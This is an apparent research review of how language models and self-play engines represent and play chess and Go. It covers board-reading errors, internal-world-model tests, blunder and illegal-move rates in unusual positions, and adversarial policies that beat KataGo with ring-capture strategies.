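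GPT-5 still misread the board at times. In one question, the FEN's row for the sixth rank was "p2bp1Np", which puts a white knight on g6. GPT-5 placed the knight on f6, as if it had skipped the "1" for the empty square there. The question asked for skewers, in which a piece attacks a valuable enemy piece with a less valuable one behind it. The correct answer was the black queen on f7 attacking the knight on g6, with a pawn behind it on h5. GPT-5 instead had the queen attacking down the f-file, through the knight to a pawn on f4. That answer would have been right if the knight had been on f6, so the only error was in reading the board.

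To measure how much such errors matter, Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts of two weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. Some of this gain is trivial, because one Structural task is to write out that same list, but that task has only 100 questions and so can account for at most about three points. The rest of the gain suggests that these models often failed because they misread the FEN.

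The *ChessQA* and blindfold results are for models from 2025 and may not reflect how well today's models do. The leading models of November 2026 make legal moves more than 99% of the time on chessbenchllm, which they could hardly do if they often misread a FEN. However, chessbenchllm shows them the board before every move, so these results are weak evidence of how well they would play blindfold.

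### A board or a collection of shortcuts?

Karvonen reads the probes and edits as evidence that a network trained on game records develops a model of the board. Others think that such networks learn many shortcuts that give the right answer in common positions. A crude example is moving the same piece again, as GPT-4.1 tends to do. A subtler one might be the rule that White's bishop can usually go to b5 once the e-pawn has moved.

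The disagreement began with Othello, a simpler board game. Karvonen describes how Li and colleagues trained a network called OthelloGPT on random games, read the board position from its internal state, and changed its moves by editing that state. A later group that included Karvonen concluded that OthelloGPT had learned "a bag of heuristics".

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of an accurate internal model. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players continue until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

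Two stricter tests check whether a model tracks the position. The first is whether it allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. For example, "1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6" and "1. c4 e6 2. d4 d5" reach the same position, so any move that is legal after one is legal after the other. The second is whether it allows different continuations after sequences that lead to different positions.

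Vafa and colleagues' main experiment trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, and they didn't test chess. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks. "Same place, same continuations" is the score on the first of the two tests, where 1 is perfect. For the last column, a program replaced 10% of the network's turns with the legal turns the network considered least likely.

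| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by probe | Same place, same continuations | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 6% |
| Shortest, with variation | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

By the usual measures, all three networks seemed to have learned the map. But the two trained on efficient routes nearly always failed when detours took them off those routes. The network trained on random walks also had the most data, 91 million routes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of route from that of the number. Still, the network trained on 31 million varied routes did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, which suggests that the kind of route mattered more.

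Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed both tests, while one trained on synthetic games passed. The amount of data differed here too. Karvonen counts about 133,000 championship games and 16 million synthetic ones.

General language models also did poorly. GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and scored only 0.21.

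These tests are harder to apply to a network that predicts human moves, because the moves leading to a position are evidence of the players' skill. Karvonen's probes distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. If two move orders reach the same position but one is typical of beginners, the network should predict different moves after each, even if it represents the position identically. The tests also treat any continuation with a probability below 1% as forbidden, so they can't distinguish a terrible but legal move from an illegal one.

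Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid both problems by counting only illegal moves. They trained 24 chess networks, each with 86 million parameters, and matched them against a program that always plays legally. On each turn, the program plays the move that makes the network give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The program succeeds if the network plays an illegal move at any point in the game.

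One network was trained on the same 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen used. The table shows the share of games in which it made an illegal move.

| How the opponent chooses its moves | Opening from the training games | After 60 random half-moves |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11% | 50% |
| To make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible | about 6% | 25% |
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | about 38% | 86% |

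All 24 networks made illegal moves, even though the ones trained on the most data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. An average over ordinary games can therefore hide many positions in which a network fails. But the test is very strict, because a network fails it by making a single illegal move. Many people who know the rules would also fail if they had to play blindfold against an opponent who could read their thoughts.

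Training on random games didn't help in chess, though it seemed to in Othello. A network trained on 10 million random chess games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against the strongest opponent. Balogh and Jelasity think the Lichess network looked more reliable because it predicts sensible moves, which lead to positions similar to those in its training data.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the networks use the board that a probe can read. Choosing moves to mislead the probe caused fewer illegal moves than choosing them at random. When the Lichess network did make an illegal move in the games meant to mislead the probe, the move would have been legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. In the other cases, the move was illegal on the probe's board too, but the network still played it. They conclude that the board has no causal role in most of their networks.

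This result may be compatible with Karvonen's edits, though it seems to contradict them. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, and Karvonen's edits had almost no effect there either. A network could use its representation of the board in the middle layers and carry an unused copy to the last layer. This is only a hypothesis, because the networks differ in their notation and training.

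Balogh and Jelasity's other argument against an internal board is weaker. Many of their networks suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 half-moves, the length of the longest games in the training data, although a true record of the board shouldn't depend on a game's length. But GPT-2-type networks learn a separate set of numbers for each place in the text, and those for later places had not been trained. That could disrupt even a network that represented the board well.

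The most likely account, which draws on both views, is that these networks represent the board mostly accurately but apply the rules to it unreliably. Karvonen's edits are hard to explain unless the network uses something like a board. But some of the network's moves are illegal even on the board that the probe recovers, which suggests that it doesn't always apply the rules correctly. This account would also fit the gap that Toshniwal and colleagues found between how well models locate pieces and how well they move them.

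### What would a decisive test look like?

A decisive test would combine the two methods. A researcher could use Balogh and Jelasity's program to find positions where a network plays an illegal move, then use probes to read the board from the network's middle layers. Where that internal board is wrong, the researcher would correct it and have the network move again. If the new move is usually legal, the original error came from losing track of the pieces. If the internal board was already right in most cases, the problem is how the network applies the rules.

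The same experiment could be run on a general language model whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek-R1. It would also show whether the model scored 5% in the blindfold test because it had no accurate internal record of the board, or because it had one but couldn't write it down.

For closed models such as GPT and Gemini, the best available option is a consistency check, in which the tester asks for the same judgement in two equivalent forms and counts the disagreements. The tester would give the model two move orders that lead to the same position and ask for every legal move after each, rather than the best move, so that the model's guesses about the players don't affect the result. Any difference between the lists would be an error, and the tester wouldn't need to know the correct list to find it.

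## When do language models blunder, and are unusual positions worse?

A model can correctly track the position of every piece, make a legal move and still give away its queen. General language models play worse and make more illegal moves in positions unlike those in recorded human games. But unusual test positions are often harder too, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the decline.

### How often do models blunder?

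Kolasani and colleagues graded moves from games against their random opponent and counted a move as a blunder if it lowered Win% by at least 30 points.

| Share of moves | GPT-4.1 Mini | o4-mini (low effort) | o4-mini (medium effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunders | 31.3% | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistakes | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Inaccuracies | 13.4% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Stockfish's best move | 4.1% | 10.8% | 19.5% |

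At these rates, GPT-4.1 Mini would blunder about 12 times in 40 moves, and o4-mini at medium effort fewer than twice.

A model can blunder on 31% of its moves only if its opponent keeps letting it back into the game. A player more than about 2.3 pawns behind has a Win% below 30, which is too low for any further move to count as a blunder. Against a strong opponent, GPT-4.1 Mini would soon be that far behind, and its measured blunder rate would fall. A random opponent keeps giving back the advantage, so the model can blunder again. The rates can be used to compare models in the same set-up, but they can't be compared with human blunder rates.

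### Three kinds of blunder

This position comes from a well-known line of the Two Knights Defence, with White to move. Capitals are White's pieces.

```
8  r . b q k b . r
7  p . . . . p p p
6  . . p . . n . .
5  n B . . p . N .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  P P P P . P P P
1  R N B Q K . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black's pawn on c6 attacks White's bishop on b5. If White castles, Black can take the bishop without losing anything in return. Such a piece is called hanging.

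White could instead take the c6 pawn with the bishop, giving check. That move overlooks Black's reply, which is to recapture with the knight on a5, winning a bishop for a pawn.

The third blunder comes from a plan that depends on a bishop's earlier position. Two moves earlier, White's bishop stood on c4. If it were still there, the knight could take the pawn on f7 and attack Black's queen and rook, and the bishop would protect the knight from the king. With the bishop on b5, the king takes the knight.

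Models make all three kinds of error. In the Kaggle final, o3 left its queen where a bishop could take it, and Grok 4 captured a pawn but missed the reply, a knight check that won Grok 4's queen. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) describes another missed reply. GPT-5, playing White, was in check and had a pawn one step from promotion. It captured on d6 with a knight, which ended the check but allowed Black's queen to give check on f2 and stop the pawn. The capture worsened White's evaluation by 992 centipawns, while a king move would have kept White winning.

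In *ChessQA*, GPT-5 made an error close to the third kind when it read a knight on g6 as being on f6 and built a tactic on it. Better calculation can prevent a missed reply but can't fix a plan based on the wrong position, and blunder rates count both errors together.

### Random openings and the imitation of weak players

Karvonen tested how well the two small chess-only networks play after random opening moves. The larger one played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level from the normal starting position, and 5,000 more that began with 20 random moves. With draws counted as half a win, its score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The smaller network's score fell from 49.6% to 15.7%.

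Random openings can leave either side with a large advantage, but that should move the score towards 50%, so it can't explain a fall to 16.7%.

Karvonen suspected that the random moves led the network to represent the players as weak and therefore to predict more weak moves. The probe that estimates the players' skill supports this, since it classified the players as low-skilled in 99.4% of 4,000 games that began with random moves.

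To test the idea further, Karvonen adjusted the network's internal signal of skill. The adjustment starts from the average of the network's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracts the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The difference, v, is a direction that roughly means "stronger players". During play, the network's internal numbers x become

```
x′ = x + αv
```

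where α sets the strength and sign of the adjustment. The network's weights and the game text stay the same.

| Larger network | Normal start | After 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 69.6% | 16.7% |
| Skill signal raised | 72.3% | 43.2% |
| Skill signal lowered | 11.9% | 5.9% |

Raising the signal recovered about half of the performance lost with the random opening. It added less than three points from the normal start, so it helped mainly in the unusual positions. Apparently, the network was able to play better in these positions but was predicting that the players wouldn't.

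The other half of the loss remains unexplained. The adjustment is crude, and a better one might recover more of the loss. The network may also be worse at calculating in positions that its training games rarely reach.

Carlini's puzzles left open whether absurd moves make a model imitate a weak player or disrupt its internal board. This result suggests that imitation explains a good part of the damage in Karvonen's network. It is uncertain whether GPT or Gemini also imitates weak players, because chat training and written reasoning both push a model towards answering which move is best rather than continuing the game.

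### Familiar, altered and random positions

Pleiss and colleagues gave general language models a single position as a FEN and asked for the best move, without a list of legal moves. They used three sets of 500 positions:

- *Familiar* positions each occur in at least 1,000 games in a Lichess database of master games. They are nearly all well-known openings.
- *Altered* positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, and none appears in the database.
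- *Random* positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The table gives the share of illegal moves. It covers moves the GPT models gave as start and end squares and moves the other two gave in standard notation.

| Model | Familiar | Altered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
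| Claude Opus 4.6 (no thinking) | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (minimal effort) | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 (moderate effort) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Every model that answered with little or no thinking made many more illegal moves as the positions became stranger. Imitating weak players can't explain this, because their recorded games contain only legal moves. These models must be misreading unusual boards or misapplying the rules to them.

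The random positions exaggerate the effect, however, because the side to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions and 3.4% of the altered ones. Most moves are illegal for a player in check, and models often overlook the check. GPT-5 at moderate effort made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the other random positions. Even when positions with a check are excluded, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rises from 32.7% in altered positions to 51.7% in random ones.

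Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves is partly due to a formatting problem. In 200 of the random positions, it began writing out its reasoning instead of giving the short structured answer the prompt asked for, and hit the 1,024-token limit. Excluding those answers, its rate was 54.3%.

The legal moves were also worse in unusual positions. GPT-5 at minimal effort lost an average of 26 centipawns per legal move in familiar positions, 292 in altered ones and 537 in random ones. In random positions, the legal moves of all three GPT models at their lowest settings were no better than moves picked at random.

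This is weaker evidence of a problem with unfamiliarity, because an ordinary error also loses more in some positions than in others. Book openings are balanced and usually offer several good moves, while a random position may have undefended queens on both sides. Leela Chess Zero, with two seconds per position, lost about 4 centipawns per move in familiar positions and 54 in random ones, so the random positions are clearly harder, even for a strong engine.

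Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on these positions. They argue that unfamiliar positions should make people slower but no less able to follow the rules. They cite an experiment in which experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when spotting a double check in unfamiliar notation. But that task is much simpler than choosing a legal move from the FEN of a position with scattered pieces. A club player given only the text string might make quite a few illegal moves too.

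### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960 offers a fairer kind of unusual position. It shuffles the pieces on the back rows before the game but keeps the normal rules of chess, apart from adjusted rules for castling. Opening theory becomes useless, but the positions are balanced enough for real games, and people play them too.

The Chess960 results here come from transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT, but these were trained only on chess. They take in a position and return a move. They learned from positions in human games paired with Stockfish's moves or evaluations, so they weren't trained to copy human mistakes.

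A network with 9 million parameters in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reached a blitz rating of 2054 on Lichess in ordinary chess, but 1539 in Chess960. The 515-point drop is only a rough measure, because the Chess960 games were against bots and Lichess rates the two forms of chess separately.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found a different pattern with a network of 270 million parameters. It reached a Lichess rating of 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. It was better than 48.5% of players in ordinary chess and 42.9% in Chess960, a small drop.

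The same network's performance fell much more in a separate tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, from just below level 3 in ordinary chess to just below level 1 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. That explanation would also fit the large drop in the earlier network's rating against bots.

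If a shuffled starting position weakens human players as much as it weakens a network of the same strength, both depend on experience, and the loss isn't a blind spot particular to the network. It looks like one only when the network is compared with a searching engine.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested single moves in positions that showed signs of a pawn promotion, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They had removed all such positions from their training data.

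| Positions | Legal moves | Matched Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with signs of promotion | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than a normal set has | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many white knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

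The network applied the rules well to boards it had never seen. In the puzzles with signs of promotion, all of its illegal moves involved a pinned piece, and it made them in only 4 of 342 positions that contained a pin.

The last column is harder to interpret because some positions have many good moves. In the Chess960 starting positions, the network chose one of Stockfish's ten best moves 88.8% of the time, so its low rate of exact matches is a poor measure of its play. Many moves also win in positions with a dozen knights against a lone king.

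The network did badly at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has to capture them all. Its Lichess rating of 1178 was higher than that of only 8.4% of players. But the network's input doesn't describe Black's new aim, so this result tests guessing new rules more than playing chess in strange positions.

Whether a position is unusual for a network depends on the data the network was trained on. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small language models to give the best move in a position. One model, trained on 13.3 million Lichess puzzles, found the right move 81.7% of the time in new puzzles that end in checkmate. Another, trained on 54,681 positions from games between Stockfish and weaker versions of itself, found the right move 2.2% of the time, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal.

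Tang attributes the difference largely to the kind of positions, but the first model was also trained on 244 times as many. The second model's training processed 25 billion characters, so it must have repeated each position thousands of times, and the model could have memorised them. A fair comparison would train both models on the same number of positions.

### New puzzles

Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles test takes its positions from simulated games with random opening moves. A weakened Stockfish plays the games, and full-strength Stockfish then selects positions where the weakened version missed the single best move. A filter removes puzzles whose answer is to take an undefended piece or to capture a more valuable piece with a less valuable one. About one in five simulated games yields a puzzle.

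This makes the test quite hard. The two best human players solved 75% of their samples, but a player rated 2265 solved only 50%, and one with an online rating of 2000 solved 40%. Each person tried about 20 puzzles, so a difference of 25 percentage points between two players could be due to chance. When Epoch AI launched the test in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%. GPT-5.2 later scored 60%.

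By contrast, GPT-5 with thinking solved 77% of the Short Tactics in *ChessQA*, according to the Lichess blog post *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*. Those puzzles came from human games. Epoch AI deliberately removed many easy captures from its puzzles, so the gap can't be attributed to unfamiliar positions alone. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, one could run the same generator with and without the random opening moves and match the two sets for difficulty.

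Epoch AI released a second version of the test on 14 October 2026. In the first version, several Claude configurations often used up their token budget before submitting a move. The new version prompts a model to continue if its answer is cut off, and to move immediately if the whole budget runs out. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 21% is from the first version, so it may understate the model's chess ability. Scores from the two versions are broadly similar but not exactly comparable.

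### Turning the board around

A consistency check changes how a position looks but not its value, so it can test unusual positions without making them harder. In *Beyond Accuracy*, first released in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate both the original and changed positions. They took three of their transformations from earlier tests of chess engines, and engines sometimes fail these checks too.

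Not every transformation preserves a position's value:

- Swapping the colours works for any position if it also flips the board from top to bottom and changes whose turn it is. An evaluation from White's point of view should then change sign.
- Mirroring the board from left to right works only if neither side can castle. The mirrored kings start on the d-file, where the castling rules don't apply.
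- Rotating the board by 180 degrees works only without pawns and castling rights. A white pawn on e2 would land on d7, one step from promotion, because White's pawns still move up the board.

Hu and colleagues removed all the pawns before rotating the positions. In the rotation set, 223 of the 500 original positions still had castling rights, as did 349 of 500 in the mirror set, and the transformation removed those rights. They therefore kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated within 80 centipawns of each other, which makes the pairs approximately equivalent.

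The first four columns below show how often a model's two evaluations agreed within 300 centipawns, after allowing for the sign change in the colour swap. This limit is generous, about the value of a knight. The "In words" column compares a model's evaluation of a FEN with its evaluation of a written list of the same pieces and squares. The last column shows how often a model rejected an impossible position, such as one with two white kings.

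| Model | Colours swapped | Mirrored | Rotated | In words | Impossible positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.8% | 97.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 65.2% | 3.2% | 94.4% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 76.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 44.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 71.0% | 9.0% | 88.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 27.2% | 3.6% | 59.8% | 96.0% |
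| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 42.8% | 10.6% | 54.2% | 55.6% |

In one position from the colour-swap set, Stockfish put White 447 centipawns behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a similar evaluation, −450. With the colours swapped, White had the advantage, but Claude again gave −450.

All six models failed on nearly all the rotated boards, and many of the failures started with misreading the position. The models declined to evaluate a rotated position 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the unrotated originals. In 818 of those refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. A FEN normally lists Black's home rows (the eighth and seventh ranks) first, but in 444 of the 500 rotated positions the white king is on one of those rows. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the usual form of FENs and can't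 reliably read unusual ones.

More than one model failed on rotated boards, though an average can make this look like one model's problem. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* drew on the first version of the study and singled out ChatGPT for changing its evaluation by about 25 pawns after a 90-degree rotation. According to the revised study, the rotation was 180 degrees and the averages can't be compared across models. GPT-5.1's average is high because it gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs, so its errors counted. The other models often refused to answer or claimed a forced checkmate, and the average leaves those pairs out.

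The choice of positions also partly explains the high agreement between FENs and written lists. Those positions came from the early moves of real games, where neither side is usually far ahead, so a model that answers close to zero both times will show high agreement. The mirrored and colour-swapped positions came from random moves and are often lopsided. The table therefore mixes the effect of the transformation with the effect of using different sets of positions.

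Rejecting impossible positions is only useful if a model also accepts legal ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96% of the impossible positions, but in 272 of the 500 rotated pairs it failed to evaluate at least one legal board. Some of these failures were technical, as were many of Kimi's missing answers. DeepSeek Chat had the opposite problem and gave a score to 279 of the 500 impossible positions. One of these had a white pawn on g1, where no white pawn can stand, and the model put White 10,000 centipawns ahead.

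Five of the six models answered without reasoning, so these results mostly show what models can do without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did reason and was no more consistent, but it differs from the others in too many ways for the comparison to show whether reasoning helps.

### Does longer thinking close the gap?

Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 at two effort levels on the same positions, so their results can separate the effect of thinking from differences between models. The table gives the average centipawn loss for legal moves only.

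| GPT-5 | Familiar | Altered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal effort | 26 | 292 | 537 |
| Moderate effort | 9 | 70 | 186 |

Thinking reduced the loss by about 65% in familiar and random positions and by about 76% in altered ones. In both rows, GPT-5 lost about 20 times as much per move in random positions as in familiar ones.

Even this understates the benefit in random positions. At minimal effort, GPT-5 found a legal move in only 35% of them, presumably the easier ones. At moderate effort it did so in 87.6%, so the moderate-effort average includes many positions where it had failed to find a legal move at minimal effort.

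Pleiss and colleagues emphasise a less favourable figure, the ratio of the loss in random positions to the loss in familiar ones. When they count an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, this ratio rises from about 16 to about 25, but the absolute difference falls from about 795 centipawns to 287. The ratio rose because GPT-5's loss in familiar positions, which was already small, fell by a larger proportion than its loss in random ones.

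They also argue that thinking is less efficient in unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one, and each thousand tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% in the familiar position and 3.8% in the random one. This comparison is biased against random positions because a loss can't fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play after 17,000 tokens would score only 5.9% per thousand. The figures show that GPT-5 thinks longer about harder positions, but they only weakly support the conclusion that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has memorised.

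The altered positions are the most relevant to real games, because they can be reached by legal moves and keep most of the usual material. In these positions, moderate reasoning effort eliminated GPT-5's illegal moves and cut the ratio of its loss to that in familiar positions from 11 to about 7.5. The remaining gap reflects both unfamiliarity and the greater difficulty of the positions, and Leela's results suggest that difficulty accounts for a good share of it.

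The newer models in this test, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, ran only at their lowest settings. Gemini 3 Flash gains more than 1,500 rating points on chessbenchllm between minimal and medium effort, so its 51.6% rate of illegal moves in random positions is a poor guide to how it would do at higher effort. A better test would run the leading models at high effort on rare but reachable positions and on familiar ones matched for material, checks and the number of good moves. It would also give the same positions to human players.

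## What do self-play engines get wrong?

Self-play engines misjudge certain positions so badly that a person who knows how to exploit the error can beat them. An engine may rate a lost position as won, or expect to win a position in which neither side can make progress. These positions rarely arise in normal games, and researchers usually had to search for them. The engines don't play illegal moves, because ordinary code rules them out.

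### How self-play leaves gaps

If both sides avoid a line of play in an engine's training games, the network gets almost no practice judging where that line leads. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) points out that every AlphaZero training game begins at the normal starting position, so a strange endgame enters the training data only if the engine's own moves lead there. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites work by Trudeau and Bowling, who found that always starting from that position can weaken training on important positions deep in a game.

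AlphaZero's search formula shows how a good move can drop out. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

```
Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n)
```

Q is the average result the search has found for the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of search visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and C controls how much the search explores. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a move with no visits has a Q of 0.

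Suppose the network gives a surprising sacrifice a probability of 0.1%, while a routine move has a Q of 0.5. With C at 1.25, the sacrifice scores only 0.025 after 400 visits, the number Zahavy and colleagues used for each training move. The search would need about 160,000 visits before the sacrifice's score matched the routine move's, or somewhat fewer in practice because C slowly grows. So the search never tries the sacrifice. The network then learns to copy the search's choices, which keeps the sacrifice's probability low.

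Engines add randomness to training games to reach positions they would otherwise miss. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's training adds noise to the move probabilities in the current position and picks early moves partly by chance. But the noise doesn't reach positions deeper in the search, and moves become less random after the first ones. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a tricky position that the network wrongly evaluates as good for White. Ordinary search never visits it, so training never corrects the error. The paper proposes a search designed to reach such positions.

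Gaps may also come from rules that are hard to learn, not only from positions missing in training. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found that AlphaZero-style training struggles with Nim, a game in which players take counters from heaps. The right move depends on whether certain totals are odd or even, so adding one counter to a heap can turn a win into a loss. Neural networks have trouble learning such rules from the noisy results of self-play, and larger boards make this harder. More varied starting positions might not fix this kind of gap.

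### A circular group beats KataGo

The best evidence of a blind spot comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. They capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine, learned by self-play and is far better than any human player.

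Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They changed ordinary self-play in three ways:

- The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
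- Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the adversary was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added code to stop KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

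A second adversary, trained against the protected version of KataGo, gets it to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
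| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the protection against early passing only in the first two rows. At 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 points, but the adversary very probably still wins more than half the time.

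The adversary loses to amateur Go players, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A program that was stronger than KataGo overall would beat the amateurs too, so the adversary must be exploiting a specific weakness. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost unbeatable.

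KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026, Korea's top player, Shin Jinseo, played a match against KataGo with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game and won the second by four and a half points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* suggests that he went on to win the series. The versions of KataGo and the time limits differed, but one of the world's best players needed two extra stones for a close match, while Pelrine could give KataGo nine.

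Other engines share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and such a program would normally win no games against these engines. People have also used the circular attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

### Three defences and how they failed

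KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. One updated version soon won all 50 games against the original adversary. But after more training against that version, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions with this defence and two defences of their own, and trained new attacks against each.

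| Defence | Attack | Engine's search | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 visits | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 visits | 42% |
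| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" ring | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" ring | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Different type of network | Ring around several small groups | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study.

The gift attack is the only one in the table without a ring. KataGo gives away two stones in a place where it needs to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. None of these failures comes closer to a misunderstanding of the rules. KataGo doesn't play the illegal move, but it fails to take the ban into account, even though its network's input marks the banned moves. Overlooking the ban can't fully explain the mistake, because the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even if the recapture were legal.

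For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat the adversaries it had trained against, but not the next one. Training that adversary took 26% as much computing power as training the KataGo version it attacked.

The researchers also trained a separate attack against the final KataGo. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page with games from the study, describes how this attack first gets KataGo to build "bamboo joints", pairs of stones with two empty points between them. These shapes are normally strong and efficient, but here they become parts of a ring. The attack is named for leaving many stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move.

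The third defence tested a theory about the cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore used self-play to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, but still lost to a ring attack, and it misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board.

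With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. Self-play gives an engine little incentive to explore other ways of playing, because its only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does. They reach this explanation by elimination, though, and accept that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally.

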